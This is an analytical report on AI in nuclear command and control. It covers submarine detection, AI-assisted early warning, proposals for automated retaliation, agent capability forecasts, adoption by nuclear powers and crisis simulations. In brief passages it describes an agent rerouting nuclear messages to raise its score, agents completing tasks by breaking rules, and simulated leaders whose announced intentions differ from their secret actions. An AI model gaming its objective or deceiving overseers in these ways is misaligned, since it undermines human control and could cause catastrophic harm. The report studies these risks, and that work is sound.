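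The result also holds for speedups smaller than tenfold. If progress becomes *k* times faster in 2030, science in year *t* will have reached the level planners expected for the year 2030 + *k*(*t* − 2030). The science they expected in 2080, when the last submarine would retire, would arrive in 2035 if *k* is 10, in 2040 if *k* is 5 and in 2055, still 25 years early, if *k* is only 2.

But a century of progress in sensing would not necessarily reveal every submarine. Physical limits might remain, and faster science would also help engineers hide submarines. Pruet and colleagues present the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast. They describe one route through superconductors, which could make sensors extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull. AI may help find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would be more practical at sea, but Pruet and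 colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough. They also find very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

Studies of existing technology are reassuring about whether submarines can stay hidden. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, offers a real but modest improvement in detection. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can survive today. Stefanick (2025) expects protection to improve faster than the threats and submarines to remain reliable for 20 years and beyond. But the last Columbia-class submarine would still have most of its service ahead of it in 2045, when those 20 years end.

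Other experts are less confident that submarines will stay hidden in the long term. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), from the Australian institute 3Ai, argued that keeping them hidden might become an "insuperable" task. Chris McGuire, a former State Department nuclear expert, told ChinaTalk that he was "profoundly worried" and would not count on submarines staying hidden even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi disagrees that the oceans will become transparent soon, but he thinks even a 10% increase in risk could change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

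China has more reason than the United States to worry about its missile submarines. It operates six to America's 14, and China Brief cites a Chinese expert who considers the Chinese submarines inferior to those of other nuclear powers. They must also pass through known chokepoints, where an enemy could place sensors. China's military is looking for ways to find American submarines too, and Probasco and colleagues found many requests for AI to detect undersea targets.

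Partial success in finding submarines could frighten the defender without making the attacker safe. Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and its enemy has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 10 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The remaining 65% chance that at least one survives to retaliate should deter any sane leader from attacking. But the defender's leaders, fearing the loss of their whole fleet, might fire early in a crisis or let submarine commanders launch on their own authority. The attacker's odds would be much better if a single new sensor exposed all the submarines at once, because the losses would no longer be independent.

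Mobile land-based missiles offer some protection because, as Horowitz notes, an attacker would have to track the launchers across a large country and hit them before they moved. The danger grows if AI makes both launchers and submarines easier to track. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large enough AI lead could undermine the balance that has discouraged nuclear attack since the 1950s.

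### Assessments that leaders depend on

Singer gives good reasons to doubt that an AI will order a nuclear launch, but he says much less about whether a president might order one because of an AI's mistaken assessment. He argues that leaders would not blindly follow AI advice against their own judgement. But AI can shape that judgement before anyone asks for advice, as in the earlier example of the missile trucks, where the president never consulted an AI.

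Singer also thinks a leader weighing a nuclear strike is extremely unlikely to ask an AI for advice. But President Trump reportedly asked Grok questions about Venezuela, which suggests that self-confidence does not stop leaders from consulting AI about the use of force, though those questions were not about nuclear weapons.

Those who want rules first have replied similarly. In *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't* (2025), Waslekar calls the nuclear powers' claim that they keep AI out of launch command "true but misleading", because they use AI to detect threats and select targets. Erin Dumbacher argues in *Foreign Affairs* that humans must also keep control of early warning, at least until engineers can prevent AI from inventing facts or being fooled. Existing pledges of human control do not resolve this because, as SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at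 the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) points out, governments have not defined which actions the pledges cover.

A sceptic could answer that presidents have always relied on assessments they cannot check themselves. The warning system already uses different sensors and several rounds of discussion to catch mistakes. Horowitz adds that militaries want their systems to work, and that AI is hard to validate, which is a major obstacle to adopting it in critical American systems. Singer could reply that false assessments are a form of misperception, which he already counts among the real dangers. His remedy is to teach political and military leaders what AI can and cannot do.

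This answer is reasonable, but it implies that a human decision offers little protection if the information behind it is wrong. The remaining disagreement is mostly about priorities. Singer dismisses "purely symbolic measures" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, and would rather improve defences and regulate hypersonic weapons. Better defences could also cause problems, because according to Yuan, Chinese analysts already see AI-assisted American missile defence as a threat to the nuclear balance.

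Governments could pursue both human control and more time for decisions. Nobel laureates asked for both in a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, along with a rule that at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. More time would also help officers catch faulty AI assessments, because they could compare an AI summary with the original intelligence before the president had to act on it.

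## The case for using AI in nuclear warning and command

Supporters of AI in nuclear command argue that faster analysis would give the president more time to check a warning and think. They also expect AI to prevent false alarms, find weaknesses in software and keep equipment working. Most would leave the launch decision to a person. A few want a system that could retaliate automatically, which needs a separate argument.

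### What American commanders want from AI

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* that his command was developing "human-led decision support tools" that use AI to help leaders respond when time is short. He complained that incompatible data formats and slow approvals kept staff from using all their information, and he wanted machines to take over work that people still did by hand. He said AI would inform decisions but must never make them. Three weeks later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*, he said that the United States had no WOPR, the computer that controls American nuclear weapons in the film *WarGames*.

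Cotton also argued that technological superiority strengthens deterrence by making adversaries less certain of their calculations. That superiority could backfire if a rival feared falling permanently behind.

His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has continued this push. When he took command, he spoke of turning "data advantage" into "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). Sarah Salem writes in *STRATCOM* that Correll told the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while replacing its nuclear forces and modernising NC3.

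These speeches show what the commanders intend but not whether the tools work. Cotton himself asked for research into unexpected behaviour, errors that cascade between AI models, and ways AI could indirectly enter nuclear decisions. People who want rules before the tools are used have much the same worries.

### Fewer false alarms

In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long explains how AI could improve early warning. An AI system could compare satellite and radar readings with records of past missile launches, and quickly add intelligence on whether the adversary's forces are ready for war or whether its submarines are on unusual patrols.

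Accurate information can make a false alarm less convincing, unlike the extra information in the earlier example of the missile trucks. Suppose a satellite reading has again raised the estimated chance of an attack to about 1%. AI then reports that the enemy's bombers are parked and its submarines are in port, a pattern 20 times less likely before a real attack than on an ordinary day. The estimate falls to about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

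But an enemy planning a surprise attack has good reason to leave its bombers parked. Any warning system can also cut false alarms by requiring more evidence, but it will then miss more real attacks. Supporters would have to show that AI reduces one kind of error without increasing the other. Long's view that AI would add only a modest risk of false alarm is an expert judgement and does not show this.

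### More time to think

Suppose officers need six minutes to assess a warning and AI cuts this to three. The president could gain up to three minutes, which is a lot when the total is under 10 minutes. But faster software cannot remove all of the delay, because ground radars cannot confirm a launch until the missile rises into view.

Someone would also have to protect the time saved, because staff could fill it with more briefings and options, or planners could start to assume that the president will decide sooner. Trond Arne Undheim warns in the journal *Survival* that AI in nuclear command leaves less time to deliberate and reason about context, according to a summary on bibliotekenes.no, a Norwegian library supplier's site. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable were most consistently cautious about speed, even though some expected AI to improve warning.

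AI could also help leaders think through crises before they happen. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that nuclear strategy rests on a few historical crises, theoretical models and a limited number of wargames. AI simulations could run many versions of a crisis and reveal which assumptions a strategy depends on. They would not need to be connected to the command system, but their lessons could mislead if the simulated leaders behave unlike real ones.

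### Finding flaws and preventing breakdowns

Strategic Command is moving its older systems to modern IT infrastructure and investing in cloud computing, which probably gives intruders more software to probe. AI can search code for errors attackers could exploit, check whether they are real and suggest repairs. The Federation of American Scientists recommends this work as an early use of AI. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity was continuing.

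A defender has an advantage in using AI to find flaws in its own software because it has the source code. It can also run the search on a copy, where a mistake by the AI cannot send or block a real order. But an enemy with similar tools can look for the same flaws, so the advantage disappears if repairs wait months for approval.

In predictive maintenance, a model learns which changes in temperature, power use or signal quality tend to come before a breakdown, so engineers can replace a part before it fails. Working communication links matter most in a crisis, when officers might mistake a broken transmitter for the effect of an enemy strike. Lin (2025), in the *Texas National Security Review*, lists predictive maintenance and better planning among the likely gains from AI.

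Long thinks agents could be especially valuable for this kind of work, including routine updates to software and encryption keys. He adds that AI might help prevent mistakes like the one in 2007, when a US Air Force bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country. He considers the added risk modest or negligible. That seems right for an agent that tracks inventories or flags a failing part, but less so for one that changes encryption keys, because a single bad update could cut off many crews at once (a common-cause failure).

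### Better plans and fewer weapons

Long also sees a role for AI in adaptive planning, which means preparing nuclear options that are not already in the president's war plans. A president who finds every prepared option too large might want a smaller one within hours. Software already helps planners choose bomber routes, and AI could speed up the rest of the work. But Long warns that options could arrive faster than leaders can consider them, so he would assess AI across the whole command system rather than one function at a time.

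Long's most ambitious example is software that redirects a strike while it is under way, though he considers it risky. Suppose a country wants to hit 100 targets with missiles that each have a 90% chance of launching successfully. Assigning two missiles to every target would take 200 missiles and cover 99 targets on average. If AI could detect failed launches and send replacements only for those, about 110 missiles would cover the same number. He suggests that a state might therefore deploy fewer nuclear weapons.

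### Why the organisation matters

Whether AI makes nuclear command safer also depends on the people and organisations using it. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists on lessons from the nuclear age for AI, Ankit Panda points out that misperception, poor communication and bad incentives inside organisations did more to cause the Cuban Missile Crisis than the bomb itself. He expects similar incentives to push organisations to deploy AI quickly and cut corners on testing. His paper is about AI in general and does not argue against using it in nuclear command.

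One of Panda's remedies is to extend the Personnel Reliability Program, which vets Americans who work with nuclear weapons. A commander could pass every existing check and still become too attached to a chatbot's advice. News reports have described people whose behaviour changed after long interactions with AI systems, and Panda thinks nuclear organisations should pay more attention to this.

Long's and Panda's arguments are compatible because Long asks which tasks suit AI, while Panda asks whether an organisation can use it responsibly. For example, a maintenance tool that is safe in a well-run command could be dangerous in one that dismisses its inspectors to save money.

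### Automated retaliation

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies want much more than decision support. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, they renew their 2019 proposal. Soon after taking office, a president would study a range of possible nuclear attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. Staff would enter these choices into the command system, which would have two modes.

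In manual mode, the software would analyse the warning and show the president the earlier choice that best fits the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, select the best-fitting choice and authorise the response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch.

The argument for this system is that retaliation deters best when it is certain. An enemy might attack if it hoped to prevent retaliation by killing the president, cutting communications or leaving too little time for a decision, and automation would remove that hope. Lowther and McGiffin also doubt that a president would decide well in the few minutes available, because presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear command exercises. That is a good reason for presidents to practise, but they could do so without automation.

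To prevent errors, several differently designed algorithms would have to agree, and a person would step in if they did not. If three algorithms each misread 1 signal in 1,000 and their errors were independent, all three would misread the same signal about once in a billion. But if one error in ten had a cause that fooled all three, such as a shared gap in their training data, that rate would rise to about once in 10,000.

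Lowther and McGiffin say their system would not give AI the authority to decide, because the president would have chosen the responses in advance. But a real attack may not resemble any scenario the president considered. Suppose the president planned for 200 missiles aimed at American silos, and the system detects three missiles of uncertain origin heading for one naval base. If the system then picked the "closest" planned response, it would be making a decision the president had not made.

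### Orlando's objection

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, answers the argument for certainty in *Survival* (2026). He argues that deterrence has depended on time, communication and people's ability to reconsider, according to a summary of his article by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet. Officers have prevented disaster by doubting an alarm and departing from procedure. Orlando thinks that human doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable, and that AI lacks moral restraint and handles unfamiliar situations badly.

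He worries about a mistaken launch after a false warning, which human reconsideration could prevent. Supporters of automation worry that an enemy will attack in the hope that nobody will retaliate, which automation could deter. A government would have to judge which failure is more likely. If automation prevented one deliberate attack every 10,000 years but caused one mistaken launch every 5,000 years, it would make nuclear war more likely.

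Orlando doubts that anyone can guarantee a ban on automated launch, and he concedes that an attacker who suspects that retaliation may be automatic will be more cautious. He compares this effect to the "madman theory", the idea that seeming irrational can make a leader's threats more believable. A state might therefore gain some deterrence from the suspicion without building an automated launch system, but its rivals might respond by building one.

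Automated threats could also help an aggressor. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. All read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Some respondents, chosen at random, read a version in which a computer would carry out the threat automatically.

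Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. It made members of parliament 9 points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates, or worried that nobody can bargain with a computer. The effects are modest and come from a hypothetical scenario in which respondents were told the system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemies that its system existed, and it would have an incentive to bluff.

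### Small or vulnerable nuclear forces

Automated retaliation is more tempting for a country that could lose its leaders and most of its weapons in one attack. The country's chance of being able to retaliate is the probability that some weapons survive multiplied by the probability that a launch order reaches them.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a large nuclear power has an *s* of 0.99 because of its submarines, and an *o* of 0.9. Its chance of retaliating is already 89%, and automation that raised *o* to 0.95 would increase it only to 94%. No sane attacker would accept either risk. A small power with an *s* of 0.1 and an *o* of 0.2 has only a 2% chance of retaliating. Raising *o* to 0.95 would increase this to 9.5%, which might deter an attacker.

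But automation does nothing to protect the weapons. To avoid losing its missiles in an attack, the small power would have to fire them before the enemy's warheads landed, so the system would have to act on warning data alone, whereas Perimeter was designed to look for signs of nuclear explosions first. The countries with the most to gain from automation may therefore need its most dangerous form. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan would also have very little time to correct a false alarm.

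Former American officials told ChinaTalk that Russia may need an automated chain of command but that the United States does not. Long notes that a leader who refuses to name a successor might even want an AI imitation of their judgement to take over after they die. Nobody knows whether such an imitation is possible or how faithful it would be.

Governments have safer ways than automation to make retaliation more likely. They can hide their weapons better, build more communication links, or let trusted commanders act if the leaders die. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening second-strike forces, partly because this would reduce the temptation to automate. These measures are much harder for a poor country, or for a ruler who fears his own generals.

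### Where supporters and critics agree

Using AI for tasks that leave time to catch mistakes has broad support. The Federation of American Scientists favours starting with maintenance, logistics, the first sorting of images and the search for software flaws. According to RTVI, Orlando also accepts AI for data analysis, intelligence and making systems more reliable. Even for these tasks, critics would still want limits on an agent that could change a live nuclear system.

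Most people on both sides also reject letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Cotton and Orlando oppose it, and Long places it at the extreme end of his risk scale. Lowther and McGiffin are the clear exception if their automatic mode counts as an AI decision, but they deny that it does.

The main disputes are about software that interprets warnings or advises leaders. Long sees real benefits in adding intelligence to early warning, while critics such as Erin Dumbacher want people to keep control of that work until AI is harder to fool. Kimball objects to AI-generated response options; Long would consider them, but with great caution. Part of the dispute over warning could depend on how the system is designed. If officers assessed the satellite and radar readings separately before seeing the AI's combined estimate, they could use its extra information without losing their independent check.

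## How soon capable agents will arrive, and how fast nuclear forces will adopt them

How urgent the dispute over warning and advisory software is depends on how quickly AI agents become able to do such work and, separately, on how quickly nuclear forces let them do it. However capable an agent is, it poses little danger inside nuclear command while nobody there uses it. Once an officer trusts it, it can do harm even if it is mediocre.

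### How fast agents are improving

The best-known measure of how fast AI agents are improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and for most tasks it uses their average time as the task's length. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to task length, and the agent's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

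METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. People often mistake the horizon for the time an agent can work unsupervised. The professionals used for comparison are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day of a job, so someone who already knew the system might need much less time.

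METR (2026) calculated that the longest time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

If that trend held, the time horizon after *m* months would be 27 × 2^(*m*/3.6) hours. It would reach about 270 hours after a year and 2,000 hours, roughly a person's work-year, after about 22 months. If growth fell back to the old rate, the horizon would be about 89 hours after a year and would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2030.

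The figure of 27 hours is uncertain, because long tasks are expensive to create and few people can be paid to spend days on them. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for one model. The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the estimated horizons of some recent models fell by up to 20%.

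The projected dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon today is 13.5 hours rather than 27, the trend reaches every milestone 3.6 months later. Nobody knows how long the current doubling time will last.

### Work that is hard to check

Most of METR's tasks are much tidier than work in a nuclear command. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score them automatically and that they involve no other agents. They rarely require careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalize a mistake. METR had already listed these limitations itself. In a nuclear crisis, an adversary may be trying to deceive the analyst, and some mistakes cannot be undone.

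METR has begun to test models on tasks that need more judgement, with less impressive results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Deciding whether a rival is dispersing its missiles out of fear or to prepare for an attack is more like these tasks than like fixing a program, because the answer cannot be checked automatically.

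Data from real workplaces also suggest that METR's headline figure of 27 hours overstates what agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly three hours, a ninth of METR's figure. Results also varied greatly by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

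The same data show rapid improvement. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task they could handle at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave agents, so the comparison is not exact.

At higher success rates, agents are limited to shorter tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's time horizons were 33 to 41 times longer. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure has grown much more slowly since June than those estimates would predict.

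### Forecasts that differ by decades

AI could improve faster still if it speeds up AI research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying whether this was happening. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them, and they attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative from their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

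This estimate led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks.

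The group's simple extensions of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and a more complex model gave February 2027 when restricted to scenarios matching METR's estimate. But several of these methods rely on data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given an acceleration this large less than a 4% chance. The surprise may mean that AI is advancing faster than they thought, or that METR's estimate is too high.

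The redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the METR report "is missing too much". According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and warns against plans that work only if AI arrives on one schedule.

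The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, got much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

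Lifland and colleagues expect AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks about two decades before the institute's panel expects it to beat 90th-percentile professionals. The first milestone is, if anything, harder, so different definitions do not explain the gap. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's visit to Anthropic, and some members may have changed their minds since, but one heavily redacted report is unlikely to move most of their forecasts by 20 years.

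AI could cause problems in nuclear command before either date. In the earlier example, the agent that rerouted nuclear messages to improve its score only had to be competent at managing networks. Superhuman AI would matter more for how long safeguards last. If AI research accelerates sharply in 2027, rules written for 2026 models could soon have to govern very different ones. AI could also upset the nuclear balance from outside the command system, for instance by helping to find submarines.

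In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they think debates about capability miss the main constraint on the pace of AI's effects, which is how slowly people and institutions adapt. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

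The evidence for this view from the Pentagon is mixed. Pentagon staff quickly started using the GenAI.mil platform, but trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a command around one. The Pentagon's plan to replace much of its nuclear command equipment also spans a decade.

### Why capability is not dependability

A time horizon is the length of task that a model fails half the time, and no warning centre could accept that failure rate. A simplified calculation illustrates how reliable an agent might be on shorter tasks. If the agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every hour of work, and its time horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). METR fits a different curve to its data.

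With a horizon of 27 hours, the agent would fail about 1 in 40 one-hour tasks and about 1 in 230 ten-minute tasks. If it completed a one-hour analysis task every hour, day and night, it would get about four wrong each week.

Suppose a command wanted no more than one failure in a million one-hour tasks. At rates this low, the chance of failure is very close to ln 2 divided by *h*, so the horizon would have to be about 693,000 hours, or 79 years of continuous work. The table shows when agents would reach various horizons at each of the two growth rates.

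| Time horizon | Failures on one-hour tasks | Date if horizons double every 3.6 months | Date if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 1 in 40 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| 270 hours | 1 in 390 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | 1 in 2,900 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 693,000 hours | 1 in 1,000,000 | Spring 2031 | Mid-2035 |

The last row gives reason for optimism only if the trend continues through almost 15 more doublings and errors really do occur at a constant rate. Agents would then become extremely dependable within five to nine years.

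METR's results contradict the second assumption. It tested an agent based on GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them and always failed at another third. On the rest, the outcome varied between attempts. An agent's failures therefore depend heavily on the task, and running it again or having several copies vote would not help with tasks it always fails.

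This pattern could help a command that tested an agent on exactly the work it would do, because the command could assign the agent only the tasks it always gets right. The pattern helps much less in a nuclear crisis, which may involve a task that nobody thought to test.

The formula may also be too optimistic about short tasks. It predicts that an agent that completes three-hour tasks half the time will complete 94% of 16-minute tasks. Naam's figure for OpenAI is 80%, so failures on these short tasks are more than three times as common as the formula predicts. The comparison is rough, but without Naam's adjustments the formula would look even worse. It also leaves out cases in which an agent completes the task by breaking a rule.

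A nuclear command would learn more from a 99% time horizon than from a 50% one, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few badly designed ones could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, but it is extrapolating from the similar trends at 50% and 80%.

None of these failure rates is the chance of a nuclear launch, because people and other systems could catch an agent's mistake. People also make mistakes, so a command deciding whether to use an agent should compare it with the officers and software that do the job now. That comparison requires data on human errors in the same tasks, which a time horizon does not provide.

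### What is known about adoption

The United States has said the most about AI in its nuclear forces. Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), written for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, compares the three countries using official documents and technical, media and industry reports. Her American examples include diagnostics for nuclear command equipment, maintenance and planning for B-52 bombers, and OpenAI models at the national laboratories. The Air Force is also testing AI-piloted aircraft that could accompany nuclear-capable ones. Saalman cautions that in some of these areas AI only "may have been" integrated.

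Most of these examples involve research, maintenance or planning, where an error could lead to a launch only indirectly. This fits with Scharre and Depp (2026), who judge that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's AI work.

AI can still enter nuclear work despite its low priority. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for giving advanced AI tools to staff, including people who maintain nuclear systems, write intelligence reports on nuclear-armed rivals and prepare briefings for senior commanders.

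Other tools are meant to predict missile launches. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American interest in "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes to stop missiles while they are on the ground. One company in this field, Rhombus Power, won a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. It reportedly also tracks North Korean missile launches for a government client.

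The contract's description does not mention nuclear weapons, so the magazine partly inferred the link to a nuclear first strike. But a false prediction would be especially dangerous in this kind of work. The rule requiring both satellite and radar evidence would offer no protection, because no missile would be in the air for either to detect. A president might have to decide from intelligence alone whether to attack a launcher.

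Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 25,000 of them were accurate, according to The New Republic. That is a success rate of 78%, with an average of 19 wrong predictions a day. We can't judge from this rate how well the software would predict a launch. If a missile unit stays in its base on 99 days out of 100, software that always predicts "no movement" will be right 99% of the time and miss every departure. The company told Politico that its software had calmed a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. If the company's account is accurate, that was a real benefit.

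China appears to be using AI closer to early warning. Saalman reports that China uses AI for decision-making and situational awareness in radars, early warning platforms and bombers, and also uses it in missile guidance. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities it wants for its nuclear forces. Orders in a nuclear campaign would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission to launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns.

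It is much less clear whether AI already supports that chain of command. Saalman writes that AI would "ostensibly" help the Chinese missile force sort data and pass on information quickly, inferring this from what such systems could do. China publishes little about its nuclear command, and most detailed accounts come from other sources. India reveals even less about nuclear uses of AI, though Saalman found signs of AI in its missile production.

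Perimeter runs on written rules, so it is not evidence that Russia now uses machine learning or agents in nuclear command. The fear that led Moscow to build it could also make newer AI attractive, but it is not publicly known whether Russian officials have pursued newer AI for that reason.

Britain and France have mostly made general statements. Britain's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) promises that humans will have political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for such use. The same year, France joined Britain and the United States in a similar commitment. Neither statement identifies the software that their nuclear forces use. For most nuclear powers, then, outsiders cannot tell whether a lack of reported uses means slow adoption or secrecy.

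### Equipment that lasts decades and models that last months

Nuclear forces buy equipment far more slowly than companies release AI models. A command aircraft or a missile submarine stays in service for decades. By contrast, METR added five successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to its measurements between August 2025 and April 2026.

A command might write the requirements for an AI warning tool and receive the finished product five years later. If AI time horizons doubled every seven months, they would by then be about 380 times longer. At the current rate they would be about 100,000 times longer, which is too extreme to treat as a forecast. Even at the slower rate, officials writing the requirements could not know what kind of AI they would be buying.

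Slow procurement allows time for testing, and other users may discover a model's flaws before a nuclear command relies on it. But a command that freezes an approved model will soon fall behind. If approval takes 18 months and time horizons keep growing at the current rate, new models will have time horizons 32 times longer than the approved model's by the time officers can use it. Officers may be tempted to ask a newer model on their office computers instead. If the command updates its model every few months, its test results will soon be for a version it no longer uses.

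The slow replacement of hardware is also a poor guide to how fast software could spread. Strategic Command's move to modern infrastructure will take years, but once it is complete, adding or replacing a model may take only days. Adoption might therefore be very slow for a decade and then speed up sharply.

The Pentagon integrated Gemini in four days, which shows how quickly it can act outside nuclear command. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so a tool could reach military staff before even this basic measurement is available.

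### Signs that the clocks are converging

High success rates on work that involves deception, scarce resources and the risk of serious mistakes would be stronger evidence of capable agents than a longer 50% time horizon. Workplace data could show such success sooner than benchmarks. Naam's objection would be much weaker if OpenAI's agents began to complete more than 95% of eight-hour tasks across many kinds of work. It would be stronger if their success rate stopped rising while benchmark scores kept climbing.

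The AI Futures Project's forecast will be fairly easy to check. If leading companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the central prediction was wrong. But if the forecast is only a year too early, the extra year would do little to help a command that needs five years to replace its equipment. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also acknowledged that it is unclear what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Nuclear commands have the same problem, since no particular number of hours would show that an agent is ready for warning analysis.

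Contracts and budgets could provide early evidence of adoption. A request to use general-purpose models in missile warning or in Strategic Command's planning would be much more significant than another million chatbot users. Permission for agents to change live communication networks, rather than only read data from them, would be too.

The most useful measurement would be the time between a model's commercial release and its first use in nuclear-related assessments. If thorough testing takes six months, a delay of three years gives testers plenty of time. With a delay of three months, officers will be relying on models that nobody has finished testing, whichever forecast of superhuman AI proves right. A government could publish this delay without revealing what the software does.

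## How AI models behave in simulated crises and in real use

A government that wants to use an AI model in nuclear-related work needs to know how the model will behave in a crisis. Testing this in a real crisis would be dangerous, so researchers use simulations. They have put language models in charge of imaginary countries, asked them to advise real countries, and given them weapons they weren't authorized to use. AI companies have also begun to report how their agents misbehave on real computer systems.

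### Twenty-one simulated crises

The best-known of these experiments is the King's College London study that helped prompt Singer's essay. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

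The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and more warheads, and the other has a much larger army. Each turn, each model assesses the situation and forecasts its opponent's next move. It then announces an intention and privately chooses an action, which may not match it. Both sides choose at the same time, so neither can wait to see what the other does.

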